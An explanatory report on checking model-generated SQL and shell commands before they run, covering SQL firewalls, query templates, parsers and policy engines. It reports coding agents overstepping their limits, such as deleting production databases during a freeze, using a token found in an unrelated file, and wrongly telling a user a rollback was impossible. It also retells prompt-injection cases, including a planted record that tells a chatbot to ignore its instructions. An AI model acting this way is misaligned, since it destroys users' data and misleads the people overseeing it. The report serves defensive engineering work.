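# Checking Model-Generated Queries and Code Before They Run

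## What is checked before a model's query or code runs, and why?

Language models write database queries, shell commands and programs, and software often runs that output on a live system before anyone has read it. A check before execution is a program between the model and the system that allows, changes or refuses each query or command. Vendors and researchers call these programs guardrails, firewalls or policy layers. This report calls them all *gates*.

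Some of these checks are older than language models. A SQL firewall, which sits in or in front of a database, compares each statement with a policy, often one learned from normal traffic. (SQL is the language programs use to query and change relational databases.) In an ordinary web application, a programmer writes each query once and tests it, and the application then sends the same few statements all day with different values. A model instead writes a new statement for every request. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) describes agents that send statements straight to a database, often with no information about it beyond its table layout, through code that a model generates for one task and that is then discarded. That code may lack the checks that programmers used to build into the application.

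### From a sentence to a statement

In an invented example, an employee of an online shop types "remove the test orders" into a chat assistant. The application sends the model a prompt containing that sentence and a description of the shop's tables. The model replies with text that contains a SQL statement. Middleware extracts the statement and passes it to the database, which checks permissions, runs it and returns a result. The model then turns the result into an answer.

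*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces this route through LangChain, a widely used middleware library, to a PostgreSQL database. The user doesn't have to write any SQL. The model turns a plain request to dump the users table into `SELECT * FROM users`, and the middleware runs it with the chatbot's access, even if the user is an outside visitor with no database account.

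An *agent* is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly making *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, and reading the results. One tool might run SQL, and another might open a shell. Shell access matters a good deal in the incidents below.

A gate can stand at several points on this route:

- **In the application.** *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) describes a small Python parser that takes the model's query and replaces each mention of a protected table with a nested query, limited to the rows that the user may read. The application knows who the user is, which helps. It can check only the queries that pass through it.
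- **In the tool server.** *AgentNLQ* (2026) runs generated SQL through a tool on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents. Its guardrails refuse insert, update, delete, drop and similar statements.
- **In a proxy in front of the database.** *Data Flow Control* (2026) presents a layer named Passant that rewrites queries so that rows violating a policy drop out of the result, and the rewritten queries run on any database system. A proxy covers every program that connects through it, but it normally has no record of the sentence that led to the statement.
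- **Inside the database.** With row-level security, the engine itself adds a condition to each query, and *Compliance in Databases* (2026) argues that policies belong there because they then hold whatever query arrives. A cruder version is to open the connection in read-only mode, as *SQL Query Engine* (2026) does, so that the database rejects a generated `DELETE` or `DROP`.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) applies access control even earlier, while the model is generating the SQL. This differs from a gate, which checks the finished statement.

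Moving the check closer to the database makes it harder to bypass but removes most of the information it could use about the user's purpose. Systems that need both that information and protection against bypass often end up with two checks.

### Injected and mistaken actions

Harmful statements reach a gate in two ways. An *injected action* is one the model takes because an attacker put instructions into text it read. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell a case in which an attacker adds a record to a jobs database, with text telling the model to ignore its instructions and report that there are no vacancies. The record has no effect until an ordinary user asks the chatbot for jobs, and the chatbot then reports that there are none. A *mistaken action* is one the model takes, without any attacker, because it misreads the task, the data or the environment. For example, when asked to remove test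 orders, it might leave out the condition that selects them and remove every order.

A model's mistake and an attack can produce identical statements. A check that examines only the statement treats both the same way, but a check that looks for signs of an attacker will miss the mistake because no attacker was involved.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 that met their criteria. In 72 of these, the agent did real-world harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. Another 89 incidents were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, and 76 of these were prompt injection.

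These counts are uncertain, partly because language models assigned the labels. When Wang and colleagues had another model label the 72 cases again, it agreed on whether an attacker was present in 66. Reporting also skews the sample, since a wiped database is obvious while data theft by injection may go unnoticed for a long time. Still, a team that designs its gate only around attackers is preparing for the attacks shown in demonstrations and neglecting most of the harm reported so far.

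### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers met a similar problem in the 1990s and eventually solved it, so it is tempting to reuse the solution. In SQL injection, a program builds a statement by gluing a visitor's input into it:

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + input + "'"
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quoted string early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. The condition is then always true, and the database returns every user.

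A *parameterised query* prevents a visitor's input from running as part of the command. The program first sends `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?`, and the database fixes the command's structure. The program then sends the input separately, and the database only compares it with names.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection has no such cure. He points out that parameterised queries work because a database engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model receives the developer's instruction and the customer's order note as one run of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted part or training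 the model to favour the developer's instructions, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks nobody is likely ever to fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

Parameterising protects a query when a programmer wrote it and the model supplies only a value, such as a customer number. It does not help when the model writes the whole statement, because the query's structure is itself untrusted.

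David C prefers an older idea, the *confused deputy*, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one and concludes that designers should assume that an attacker who reaches the model has direct access to its tools. Protection then has to come from deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, which is the strongest form of the case for gates. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

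The argument concerns attackers only. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly could still forget a `WHERE` clause.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. During a declared freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin then received a message from the agent that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The application was a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, but the data was real, and Lemkin estimated that he lost around 100 hours of working time.

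The destructive call seems to have been a shell command. In screenshots that heise online quotes, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission after the database "appeared empty". This evidence is weak because the agent was wrong about the rollback and, by its own account, the database already looked empty before the command ran. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, they assumed instead that a test suite had triggered it by recreating a table in the shared database.

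If the command was `db:push`, the model wrote no SQL. Scripts with that name usually call a schema tool such as Drizzle Kit. According to Drizzle's documentation, its push command compares the table definitions in the project with the structure of the database, generates SQL from the differences and applies it. No published account names the tool Lemkin's script called. With any tool of this type, a check on model-written SQL would have had nothing to inspect, while a proxy or a gate inside the database would have received the statements the tool generated. But a rule that blocked them would have been hard to justify, because Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production, and schema changes are routine in testing.

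Replit has since separated the development and production environments. Its current documentation, *Production Databases*, states that the agent cannot modify the production database. It adds that changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables, still carry over to production, but only when the user publishes.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* is Alexey Grigorev's account of a February 2026 incident at DataTalks.Club, the platform for data courses that he runs. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a *state file* listing the real resources it manages. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one started to create everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates and copied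 over an archive from the old machine. The agent unpacked the archive, replacing the new state file with the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`, which now targeted the production systems listed in the old file.

The database, the network, the load balancers and all the automated snapshots were deleted. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for handing the commands over to the agent, which he says had advised him to keep the two projects separate.

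Here the call went from the shell through Terraform to Amazon's cloud interface. No SQL reached the database, so a query check would not have caught the call. A check on shell commands would have received `terraform destroy`, which is the same command whether the state file lists duplicates or production. Only a check on Terraform's plan, the list of changes it computes beforehand, could have shown that the database was included.

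PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in April 2026. The tool met a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the copy of the system used for trials, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single `volumeDelete` web request to Railway, the hosting provider. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. Crane was left with a three-month-old copy, and customers at rental desks found that their bookings were gone.

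Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the call but differs on some of the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Deletions could be undone for 48 hours if made through Railway's dashboard, but not through the older interface used for this call. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the recovery came about two days after the loss.

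Again, the database engine received no statement. A gate on the agent's shell could have matched the word `volumeDelete`, but only if someone had listed that operation, which is specific to one hosting company and appeared in a quoted string inside a web request. Railway's own interface did check the request, and carried it out because the token was valid and had the required permission.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) notes, before presenting its own controlled study of database damage, that the agent's instructions did not stop it in any of the three cases, and that each time the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. Three notorious cases are not a representative sample, since a `DROP TABLE` that a gate refused does not make the news. But they do show that a gate on SQL protects only one route to the data, and that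 an agent with a shell has others.

### What a parser finds in one line

Where SQL does pass through a gate, the gate has to work out what the statement would do. Take one that the shop's assistant might write:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test';
```

A *parser* first splits the line into its smallest units: the keyword `DELETE`, the name `orders`, the text `'test'` and so on. It then applies the grammar of SQL and builds a *syntax tree*, in which each clause, name and value has a place:

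```
DELETE
├── table: orders
└── where: =
    ├── column: status
    └── text: 'test'
```

A rule can now refer to the structure, for example "refuse any `DELETE` that has no `where` branch". Searching the raw text for the word `WHERE` is much weaker than this rule. `DELETE FROM orders -- WHERE status = 'test'` contains the word, but two hyphens start a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line and deletes every order. The tree for that line has no `where` branch, so the rule blocks it. Text search can also block harmless queries, such as a search of a log for entries marked "DELETE". Checking the tree is reliable only if the gate parses the text the same way the database does. If they parse it differently, which is called a *parser mismatch*, the database runs a different statement from the one the gate approved.

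*Static analysis* means working out the properties of a query or program from its text, without running it. This has limits. If the condition in this same line were `status = status`, the tree would still have a `where` branch, but the statement would remove every order that has a status. The tree also doesn't contain the number of matching rows, which depends on the data, or the name of the server that receives the statement, so a cleanup meant for staging still parses when it is sent to production.

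Rules over such trees can be written as a *denylist*, which blocks only what it lists, or an *allowlist*, which blocks everything it doesn't list. An allowlist therefore blocks statements that nobody anticipated, while a denylist lets them through. AgentNLQ's guardrail is a denylist of nine statement types that doesn't include `GRANT`, which hands out permissions. An allowlist that permitted only `SELECT` would block `GRANT`. But it would also block a reasonable request to describe a table, and in many databases it would allow a `SELECT` that calls a function that deletes rows.

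*Least privilege* means giving each account only the permissions its work needs and having the database or operating system enforce those limits. If the assistant's account has read-only access, a generated `DELETE` fails however the model or an attacker phrases it. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* recommends database roles for this reason, but notes that while they protect the data from changes, an account that can read the users table can usually read all of it. The PocketOS token violated least privilege because Crane had created it to manage domain names, but it could also delete storage.

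### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can err by allowing a harmful action (a *missed action*) or by blocking a legitimate one (a *false refusal*). Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, and how many more depends on how rare harmful actions are.

Suppose that the shop's assistant produces 10,000 statements a day, of which 5 would do harm. All figures in this table are invented:

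| Gate | Harmful statements stopped | Missed actions | Legitimate statements refused | Share of refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 5 | 0 of 9,995 | – |
| Loose | 3 of 5 | 2 | 10 (0.1%) | 23% |
| Medium | 4 of 5 | 1 | 100 (1%) | 4% |
| Strict | 5 of 5 | 0 | 500 (5%) | 1% |

Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because having no gate gives the right answer 99.95% of the time. The medium gate stops 80% of harmful statements and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones, so staff face 104 refusals a day, 100 of them wrong, and one harmful statement still runs. The strict gate stops every harmful statement as long as people tolerate it, but it also produces 500 false refusals a day. After a week of those, somebody will probably start approving refused statements without reading them or switch the gate off, and harmful statements will run again.

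The last column follows from a short formula. If $\pi$ is the share of statements that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful ones that the gate refuses and $f$ the share of legitimate ones that it refuses, then

$$\text{share of refusals that were right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ dominates the result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) applies the same formula to detectors that read records of finished agent sessions. One detector scored 0.879 on a common ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. The eleven published evaluations that the paper audited mostly hide this problem, because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of their test samples.

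*StepShield* (2026) compares two kinds of detector for misbehaving agents. One matched fixed patterns. It caught 86% of the bad behaviour but also flagged 78% of the good, so 91% of its alerts were false. The other, a language model used as a judge, caught 95.4% of the bad behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good, and about 60% of its alerts were right. That share depends on how common bad behaviour is, and 8.1% of the test cases were bad. At the invented shop, where 5 in 10,000 statements are harmful, the same judge would refuse about 560 legitimate statements a day and stop fewer than five harmful ones.

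One way to reduce wrongful refusals is to check only the statements that change or delete data. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 statements do so, and that all 5 harmful ones are among them. If the medium gate checks those 200 and lets every read pass, it still stops 4 harmful statements but wrongly refuses only about 2, so about two-thirds of its refusals are correct. This improvement depends on reads being harmless. If a shop's greatest risk is a stranger copying the customer table, the gate would miss it, because copying the table only requires reading it.

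## Can a model be limited to queries approved in advance?

The simplest way to control a model's SQL is to have developers write every query in advance. They test each query and leave gaps for values such as a date or a customer number. The model then picks one of these *query templates* and supplies the values.

Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* (2026) is an open-source server that can offer such templates to agents as tools. The developer describes each tool in a configuration file. For the invented shop, an entry might look like this:

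```yaml
kind: tool
name: delete_test_orders
type: postgres-sql
source: shop-db
statement: |
  DELETE FROM orders
  WHERE status = 'test' AND store_id = $1
description: Remove the test orders of one store.
parameters:
  - name: store_id
    type: integer
    description: The store's number.
```

The model reads the description and replies with a tool call that names `delete_test_orders` and gives a store number. According to Google's *postgres-sql* reference page, the server runs the text as a prepared statement and inserts the value at `$1`. This is the parameterised query from the previous section, except that a model supplies the value instead of a visitor. So the model cannot omit the `WHERE` clause when it uses this tool, and an attacker who controls the model cannot turn the deletion into a `DROP TABLE`, though the model can still give the wrong store number.

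Developers can also restrict the values a model can supply. The *Tools* page of Google's documentation describes lists of allowed values, and minimum and maximum settings for numbers. It also describes *authenticated parameters*, which the server fills from the token that proves who has logged in. A tool that shows a customer's orders should get the customer number this way. If an attacker persuades the model to ask for somebody else's orders, the query still returns those of the person logged in.

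What Google calls a *template parameter* undoes much of this protection. Its value goes into the statement as plain text before the database prepares it, so that a single tool can serve many tables, as in `SELECT * FROM {{.tableName}}`. This is the old practice of inserting input directly into a command. Google warns that it is prone to SQL injection and advises developers always to list the permitted values.

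The Toolbox also comes with ready-made tools, including `postgres-execute-sql`, which runs whatever SQL the model writes. Google considers these tools typically safe only while a developer is watching, and calls letting a model run arbitrary queries in production "highly dangerous". But Google Cloud hosts an `execute_sql` tool that, according to its *MCP Tools Reference*, runs any valid statement, including those that change permissions or table structure. An agent connected to a database "through MCP" may therefore be limited to a short list of fixed queries or able to run any SQL it writes.

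### Learning the list from traffic

Templates suit a new application. An old one may send thousands of different statements from code that nobody has read in years, and for that case database vendors sell firewalls that learn the list by watching. Oracle SQL Firewall, which runs inside the database engine from version 23ai onwards, works roughly as follows, according to Oracle's documentation and a longer set of answers from Oracle (2024):

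1. **Capture.** An administrator chooses a database account and turns on capture while the application does its normal work. The firewall records the statements that the account runs, leaving out any that fail.
2. **Normalise.** It strips comments and surplus spaces, and replaces every literal value (a number, a date, a piece of quoted text) with a symbol.
3. **Sign.** It hashes the normalised statement together with the full names of the tables and other objects that the statement touches. The result is a short fingerprint called a *signature*.
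4. **Record the context.** For each connection it notes the client's network address, the operating-system user and the program.
5. **Review.** When new statements stop appearing, the administrator ends the capture, looks through what it collected and generates the allowlist.
6. **Enforce.** The firewall compares each new connection and statement with the list. It logs whatever doesn't match and, if the administrator has chosen blocking, refuses it. A refused statement returns an error and the session continues, whereas a connection from an unknown context ends.

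The check runs after the engine has compiled the statement and identified the objects its names refer to, so an alias for a table does not hide the table. In Oracle's own tests, the check added less than 1.5% to processor load per transaction, even when every statement broke the policy.

For agents, the context check may be the more useful of the two checks. Suppose a coding agent finds the application's database password in a file and connects from a developer's laptop. The laptop's address is not on the list, so the connection fails before the agent has sent any SQL. But the firewall checks the context only when the session starts, so this check doesn't stop an agent that uses the application's usual connection.

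Oracle warns of a surge in violations when an application update introduces new, authorised statements, and if the firewall is set to block violations, each of these is a false refusal. Oracle's claim in the same document that the firewall produces no false positives is true only because it defines a violation as any statement not on the list. An administrator can fix a false refusal by copying the statement from the violation log to the allowlist, which takes effect immediately, but a tired administrator can approve a harmful statement the same way. A harmful statement that succeeds during the capture period will also go on the list unless the reviewer notices it.

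### An approved query with the wrong date

A more basic weakness comes from the second step, where the firewall discards the values.

Suppose that the shop keeps its order history for ten years and that an agent removes the expired month at the start of each new one. On 1 December 2026 the oldest records are from November 2016, and the right statement is

```sql
DELETE FROM order_history WHERE order_date < DATE '2016-12-01';
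```

The agent gets one digit wrong:

```sql
DELETE FROM order_history WHERE order_date < DATE '2026-12-01';
```

The first statement deletes a month of orders and the second deletes ten years of them. With `?` for the firewall's symbol, both normalise to

```sql
DELETE FROM order_history WHERE order_date < DATE ?
```

The two statements act on the same table, so they have the same signature. The administrator approved that signature months ago, when the date was correct, so the firewall allows the second statement and logs no violation. A rule that refuses any `DELETE` without a `WHERE` would also allow it.

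Signatures also discard values that a programmer meant to be fixed. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test'` has the same signature as `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid'`. A query for customer 17's address has the same signature as a query for customer 18's, which helps an attacker who controls the model read other people's records one at a time. This matters less in an ordinary application, because the program's code decides which values go where. When a model chooses the values, the firewall checks only the query's shape, so a harmful value can get through.

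A template has the same problem wherever it leaves a gap, so a template with a free date parameter would also have deleted the ten years. But the developer chooses where the gaps are, and this deletion doesn't need one:

```sql
DELETE FROM order_history
WHERE order_date < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '10 years';
```

The database now computes the date, so the worst the agent can do with this tool is run it on the wrong day, which removes only expired records. If different tables need different retention periods, the developer can make the number of years a parameter and set its minimum to the shortest time the shop must keep records. For any tool that deletes data, it's worth checking whether the model really has to supply each parameter.

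### Comparing a query with what the programmer intended

Checking a query by its structure comes from work on preventing SQL injection. *AMNESIA* (2005), by Halfond and Orso, derives the legitimate structures from the application's source code. The tool finds every place in a Java program that sends a query, works out which strings the code could build there, and turns them into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each step is a SQL keyword, an operator or a placeholder for a value. When the program runs, the tool refuses any query that does not follow a path through the automaton. In tests on seven web applications, it stopped all 1,470 attacks and blocked none of 3,500 legitimate accesses. Because it works from the code, it also doesn't need good training traffic. Halfond and Orso criticise an earlier detector that learned from typical queries because it could raise many false alarms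 if its training set was poor. The same criticism applies to an allowlist learned from a short capture of traffic.

Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), gave the idea an exact definition. Their method puts markers around each piece of user input and follows the markers into the finished query. It then parses the query and requires that every piece of input fill one complete node of the syntax tree, of a kind that the policy allows. In

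```sql
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname = 'John' AND cardtype = 2
```

the input `2` is a single number node. If an attacker enters `2 OR 1=1` instead, the tree splits the input between two conditions, no node holds exactly that text, and the check fails. On real web applications the method made no errors in either direction and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

These results depend on having something trustworthy to compare queries with. AMNESIA uses the source code. Su and Wassermann use the constant parts of each query, which they explicitly assume represent the programmer's intention. If a programmer mistakenly writes a query that drops a needed table, their definition therefore does not count it as an attack.

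When a model writes the whole query, none of the query's text is constant. In the LangChain route that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian trace, an analysis of the source code would find only a variable that can hold any text. Under the 2006 definition, the entire statement is input and corresponds to the root of the syntax tree. A policy that permits only values as input therefore rejects every query, while one that permits whole statements accepts every query. The user's intention exists only as an English request, which has no query syntax tree to compare.

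The organisation's past questions and queries can serve as a partial substitute. Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi (2025), in *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions*, built a system called TeCoD from past questions that experts had paired with correct SQL. It masks the values in each stored query to make a template. When a new question arrives, a small trained model checks whether it fits a stored template. If it does, the language model may generate only the missing values. On questions with a matching template, TeCoD raised the share of correct results from about 60% to almost 90%.

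Jivani and colleagues designed TeCoD for accuracy, and it would not limit a model to approved queries, because the language model generates SQL freely when a question matches no template. A stricter version would refuse those questions, but it would still depend on the matcher, which chose or rejected templates correctly 91% of the time. Jivani and colleagues point out that a wrong template guarantees wrong SQL. If that template deletes data, the query would delete data by mistake even though every part of it had been approved.

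### How often do people ask the same thing?

An approved list is more practical when new requests often repeat old ones. Jivani and colleagues studied the workload of a large bank, where executives sent questions in plain language to data warehouse administrators. They grouped the resulting queries by template, keeping table and column names but masking values, which is close to what a SQL firewall stores. Around 30% of the queries had a structure that appeared only once, and another 22% had one that appeared exactly twice. They estimate that over half of the queries would have matched an earlier query's template if the queries had arrived one after another.

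That is good for accuracy, but an allowlist that learned only from earlier queries would have refused at least 41% of legitimate work, made up of all the one-off queries (30%) and the first of each pair (11%). The strict gate in the previous section's table refused 5%, and even that looked hard to tolerate. These figures come from one bank, where the questions were analytical, so an allowlist for looking up account balances would probably refuse far fewer queries. A model's queries might be refused more often than the bank's figures suggest if it writes the same query in different ways on different days.

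Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They reduced 20,489 queries over 376 databases to templates and found that about 600 templates cover 70% of them, which leads them to suggest that templates could be safer, cheaper and easier to audit than free generation. The trouble is what their templates leave out. To get to 600 they replaced table and column names as well as values, so the most common patterns include

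```sql
SELECT variable FROM variable WHERE variable = string
```

Such a template covers both a lookup of a product's price and a lookup of an employee's salary, so nobody could approve it as a security rule. An organisation would have to approve far more than 600 real queries. Even with names removed, covering 90% of the queries takes 2,565 templates. Two of the benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 1.0, supplied 87% of the sample, and Jivani and colleagues note that these do not preserve how often questions recur in practice. The study shows that most questions have simple structures, but it gives little indication of how many approved queries an organisation would need.

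Li and colleagues also mention that SQL has no canonical form, which is a difficulty for every method here. Two queries that look quite different can return the same rows, and if only one has been approved, a firewall will block the other.

### Who is right about fixed queries

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues make the best-known case for fixed lists in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current language models, and propose restricting what agents can do. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. In the strictest of their six patterns, the *action selector*, the model responds to a request by picking one of several predefined actions, which may include SQL queries with placeholders. Injected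 text can't add an action to the list, and they call one such design "trivially immune" to prompt injection.

The immunity also requires that the results of an action not go back to the model. Suppose the shop's agent has only approved tools but reads the orders that they return. An attacker can write in an order note that store 14 needs its test orders removed, and the agent may then call the approved tool `delete_test_orders` with 14. Agents built on Google's Toolbox will often read query results in this way. The flight search in Google's documentation includes an instruction to choose the flight closest to today if the query returns several, which the model can do only by reading them. A fixed list still limits the damage to what the approved queries can do with the values they accept, which may be very little if the list is well designed.

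Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the action selector, which limits a model to actions approved in advance, makes it less useful. A customer service chatbot with a list of approved requests refuses harmless requests that its developers didn't anticipate. In an assistant that searches a user's files, hard-coding the commands removes most of the benefit of using a language model. For an agent that answers questions from SQL databases, they don't recommend the action selector. Instead, they let the model write the query and have generated code process the results without calling a model. This prevents text hidden in the database from reaching the model, but the model also can't look at a result and decide that it needs another query.

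Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, object that predefined queries require developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. They would rather let agents send arbitrary queries and have the database control where the data flows. The bank's figures support their objection. When 30% of questions are one of a kind, developers won't have written templates for them in time, and people will go back to asking an administrator or find an account with fewer restrictions.

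Oracle likewise recommends approved statements for application accounts with a settled set of queries. For administrators and others who write queries as they go, it says statement policies are usually unsuitable and recommends checking only the connection context. A model that writes SQL from questions behaves like the second group. For agents, Oracle now sells a different control. It argues that nobody can practically review or test the SQL that agents build as they work, and its *Deep Data Security FAQ* (2026) describes permissions on rows, columns and single cells based on the person the agent is acting for. These permissions would stop the agent from reading customer 18's address on behalf of customer 17, but they would not have stopped the deletion with the wrong date if the person behind the agent had the right to delete order history.

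The answer depends on the work. Fixed queries are the right choice for scheduled jobs like the monthly deletion, and for a public chatbot that looks up orders and files returns. In these cases the requests are few and predictable, the user may be hostile, and a refused request leads only to a call to customer service. Fixed queries also suit most actions that change data, even in systems that allow free reading, because an organisation usually has far fewer legitimate ways to change its records than to query them. Adding a SQL firewall behind the templates takes little extra work, because the account sends only a few dozen statements and a short capture is enough to list them all. Any other statement from that account is then a real warning.

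An analyst trying to find out why sales fell in March needs queries that nobody has written yet, and each answer suggests the next one. An agent limited to approved templates would be useless for this. The analyst's agent needs a read-only account, permissions that match the analyst's, and rules that can be applied to queries it has never run before.

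## How does a program decide whether a new SQL query is allowed?

A program can check new SQL queries if its rules refer to tables, columns and functions instead of whole queries. It parses each query into a syntax tree, works out what each name in the tree refers to, and compares the result with a written policy. A program that applies written rules to a parsed action in this way is called a *policy engine*.

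Suppose that the manager of store 14 asks the invented shop's assistant, "Who have been our best customers since the start of November?" The shop runs PostgreSQL, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total) AS spent
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE order_date >= DATE '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
ORDER BY spent DESC;
```

The SQL is valid, but it adds up orders from every store, because the model overlooked the word "our". The shop has this policy for store managers:

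- They may run one `SELECT` at a time.
- From `customers` they may read `id`, `name` and `city`. From `orders` they may read `id`, `customer_id`, `order_date`, `status` and `total`.
- They may use the functions `COUNT`, `SUM` and `AVG`.
- They may see only their own store's orders, and at most 100 rows of any result.

### Parsing the statement and resolving its names

The gate has to parse the query by the rules of the database that will run it. PostgreSQL treats a word in double quotes as the name of a column or table, while MySQL by default treats it as text. If the shop's gate used MySQL's rules for a PostgreSQL database, it could mistake a column of email addresses for harmless text. *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, a guide from the makers of the SQL-checking tool HeimdaLLM, identifies the grammar as the main risk of this approach, because SQL is complex and every database has its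 quirks. Shell commands are even harder to parse reliably. The gate should refuse any statement it can't parse, since the database may still be able to run it.

The manager's query parses to this tree:

```
SELECT
├── output
│   ├── column: c.name
│   └── function: SUM, labelled spent
│       └── column: o.total
├── from
│   └── join
│       ├── table: customers, alias c
│       ├── table: orders, alias o
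│       └── on: o.customer_id = c.id
├── where: order_date >= 2026-11-01
├── group by: c.id, c.name
└── order by: spent, descending
```

A string of SQL can hold several statements separated by semicolons, so a parser returns a list of trees, one for each statement. Here the list has one tree, as the policy requires. If it had two, the gate would refuse the whole string. Counting semicolons in the text would be unreliable, because a semicolon can also occur inside a quoted value.

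The gate next checks the type of statement. The root of the tree is `SELECT`, but the gate must also check the nodes below it, because in PostgreSQL a `SELECT` statement can contain a `DELETE` in its `WITH` clause, and `SELECT INTO` creates a new table. The manager's query has neither, so it passes this check.

To interpret the names in the tree, the gate has to connect them with real tables. The alias `c` stands for `customers` and `o` for `orders`. `order_date` has no table in front of it, so the gate looks in its copy of the *schema*, the list of tables and their columns, and finds that only `orders` has a column of that name. `spent` is a label for the sum, not a stored column. If the model had written `SELECT *`, the gate would have to replace the star with every column of both tables, including the email addresses.

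PostgreSQL can also hold several tables called `orders` in different namespaces, and it picks one by following a search path. The gate follows the same path and writes the full names into the tree:

```
SELECT
├── output
│   ├── public.customers.name
│   └── SUM
│       └── public.orders.total
├── from
│   └── join
│       ├── public.customers
│       ├── public.orders
│       └── on: public.orders.customer_id = public.customers.id
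├── where: public.orders.order_date >= 2026-11-01
├── group by: public.customers.id, public.customers.name
└── order by: the sum, descending
```

Every name now refers to exactly one thing, so the query passes this step too. A name that matched two columns, or none, would be a reason to refuse the query. A gate outside the database can get this step wrong if its copy of the schema is out of date. Oracle's firewall avoids that problem because it runs inside the engine.

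### Checking tables, columns and functions

Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, state the permission rule compactly. Let $\mathrm{Perm}(q)$ be the set of all combinations of table, column and operation that a query $q$ needs, and let $\Pi_r$ be the set that role $r$ has. The gate allows the query only if

$$\mathrm{Perm}(q) \subseteq \Pi_r.$$

For the manager's query, the comparison looks like this:

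| Column the query reads | Where it appears | In the manager's policy? |
|---|---|---|
| `customers.name` | output, grouping | yes |
| `customers.id` | join, grouping | yes |
| `orders.total` | inside `SUM` | yes |
| `orders.customer_id` | join | yes |
| `orders.order_date` | date condition | yes |

Only two of the five columns contribute to what the manager will see, but the gate has to check all five. A query can reveal information about a hidden column without displaying it. For example, a list of employees whose salary exceeds 50,000 shows no salaries, but the reader still learns that each person earns more than that. Fei and Yang therefore use SQLGlot, an open-source parser, to collect columns from joins, conditions, grouping and sorting as well as from the output. In their example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. The model writes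 a query that joins the sales table to the employee table, but the analyst isn't allowed to read employee numbers or departments there, so the database rejects the query.

The only function in the manager's tree is `SUM`, which is on the allowlist. The list matters even when queries can only read data, because PostgreSQL has functions that read files on the server or end other people's sessions. HeimdaLLM's guide also suggests rules about joins. A join without a condition pairs every customer with every order, which could keep a large database busy for hours.

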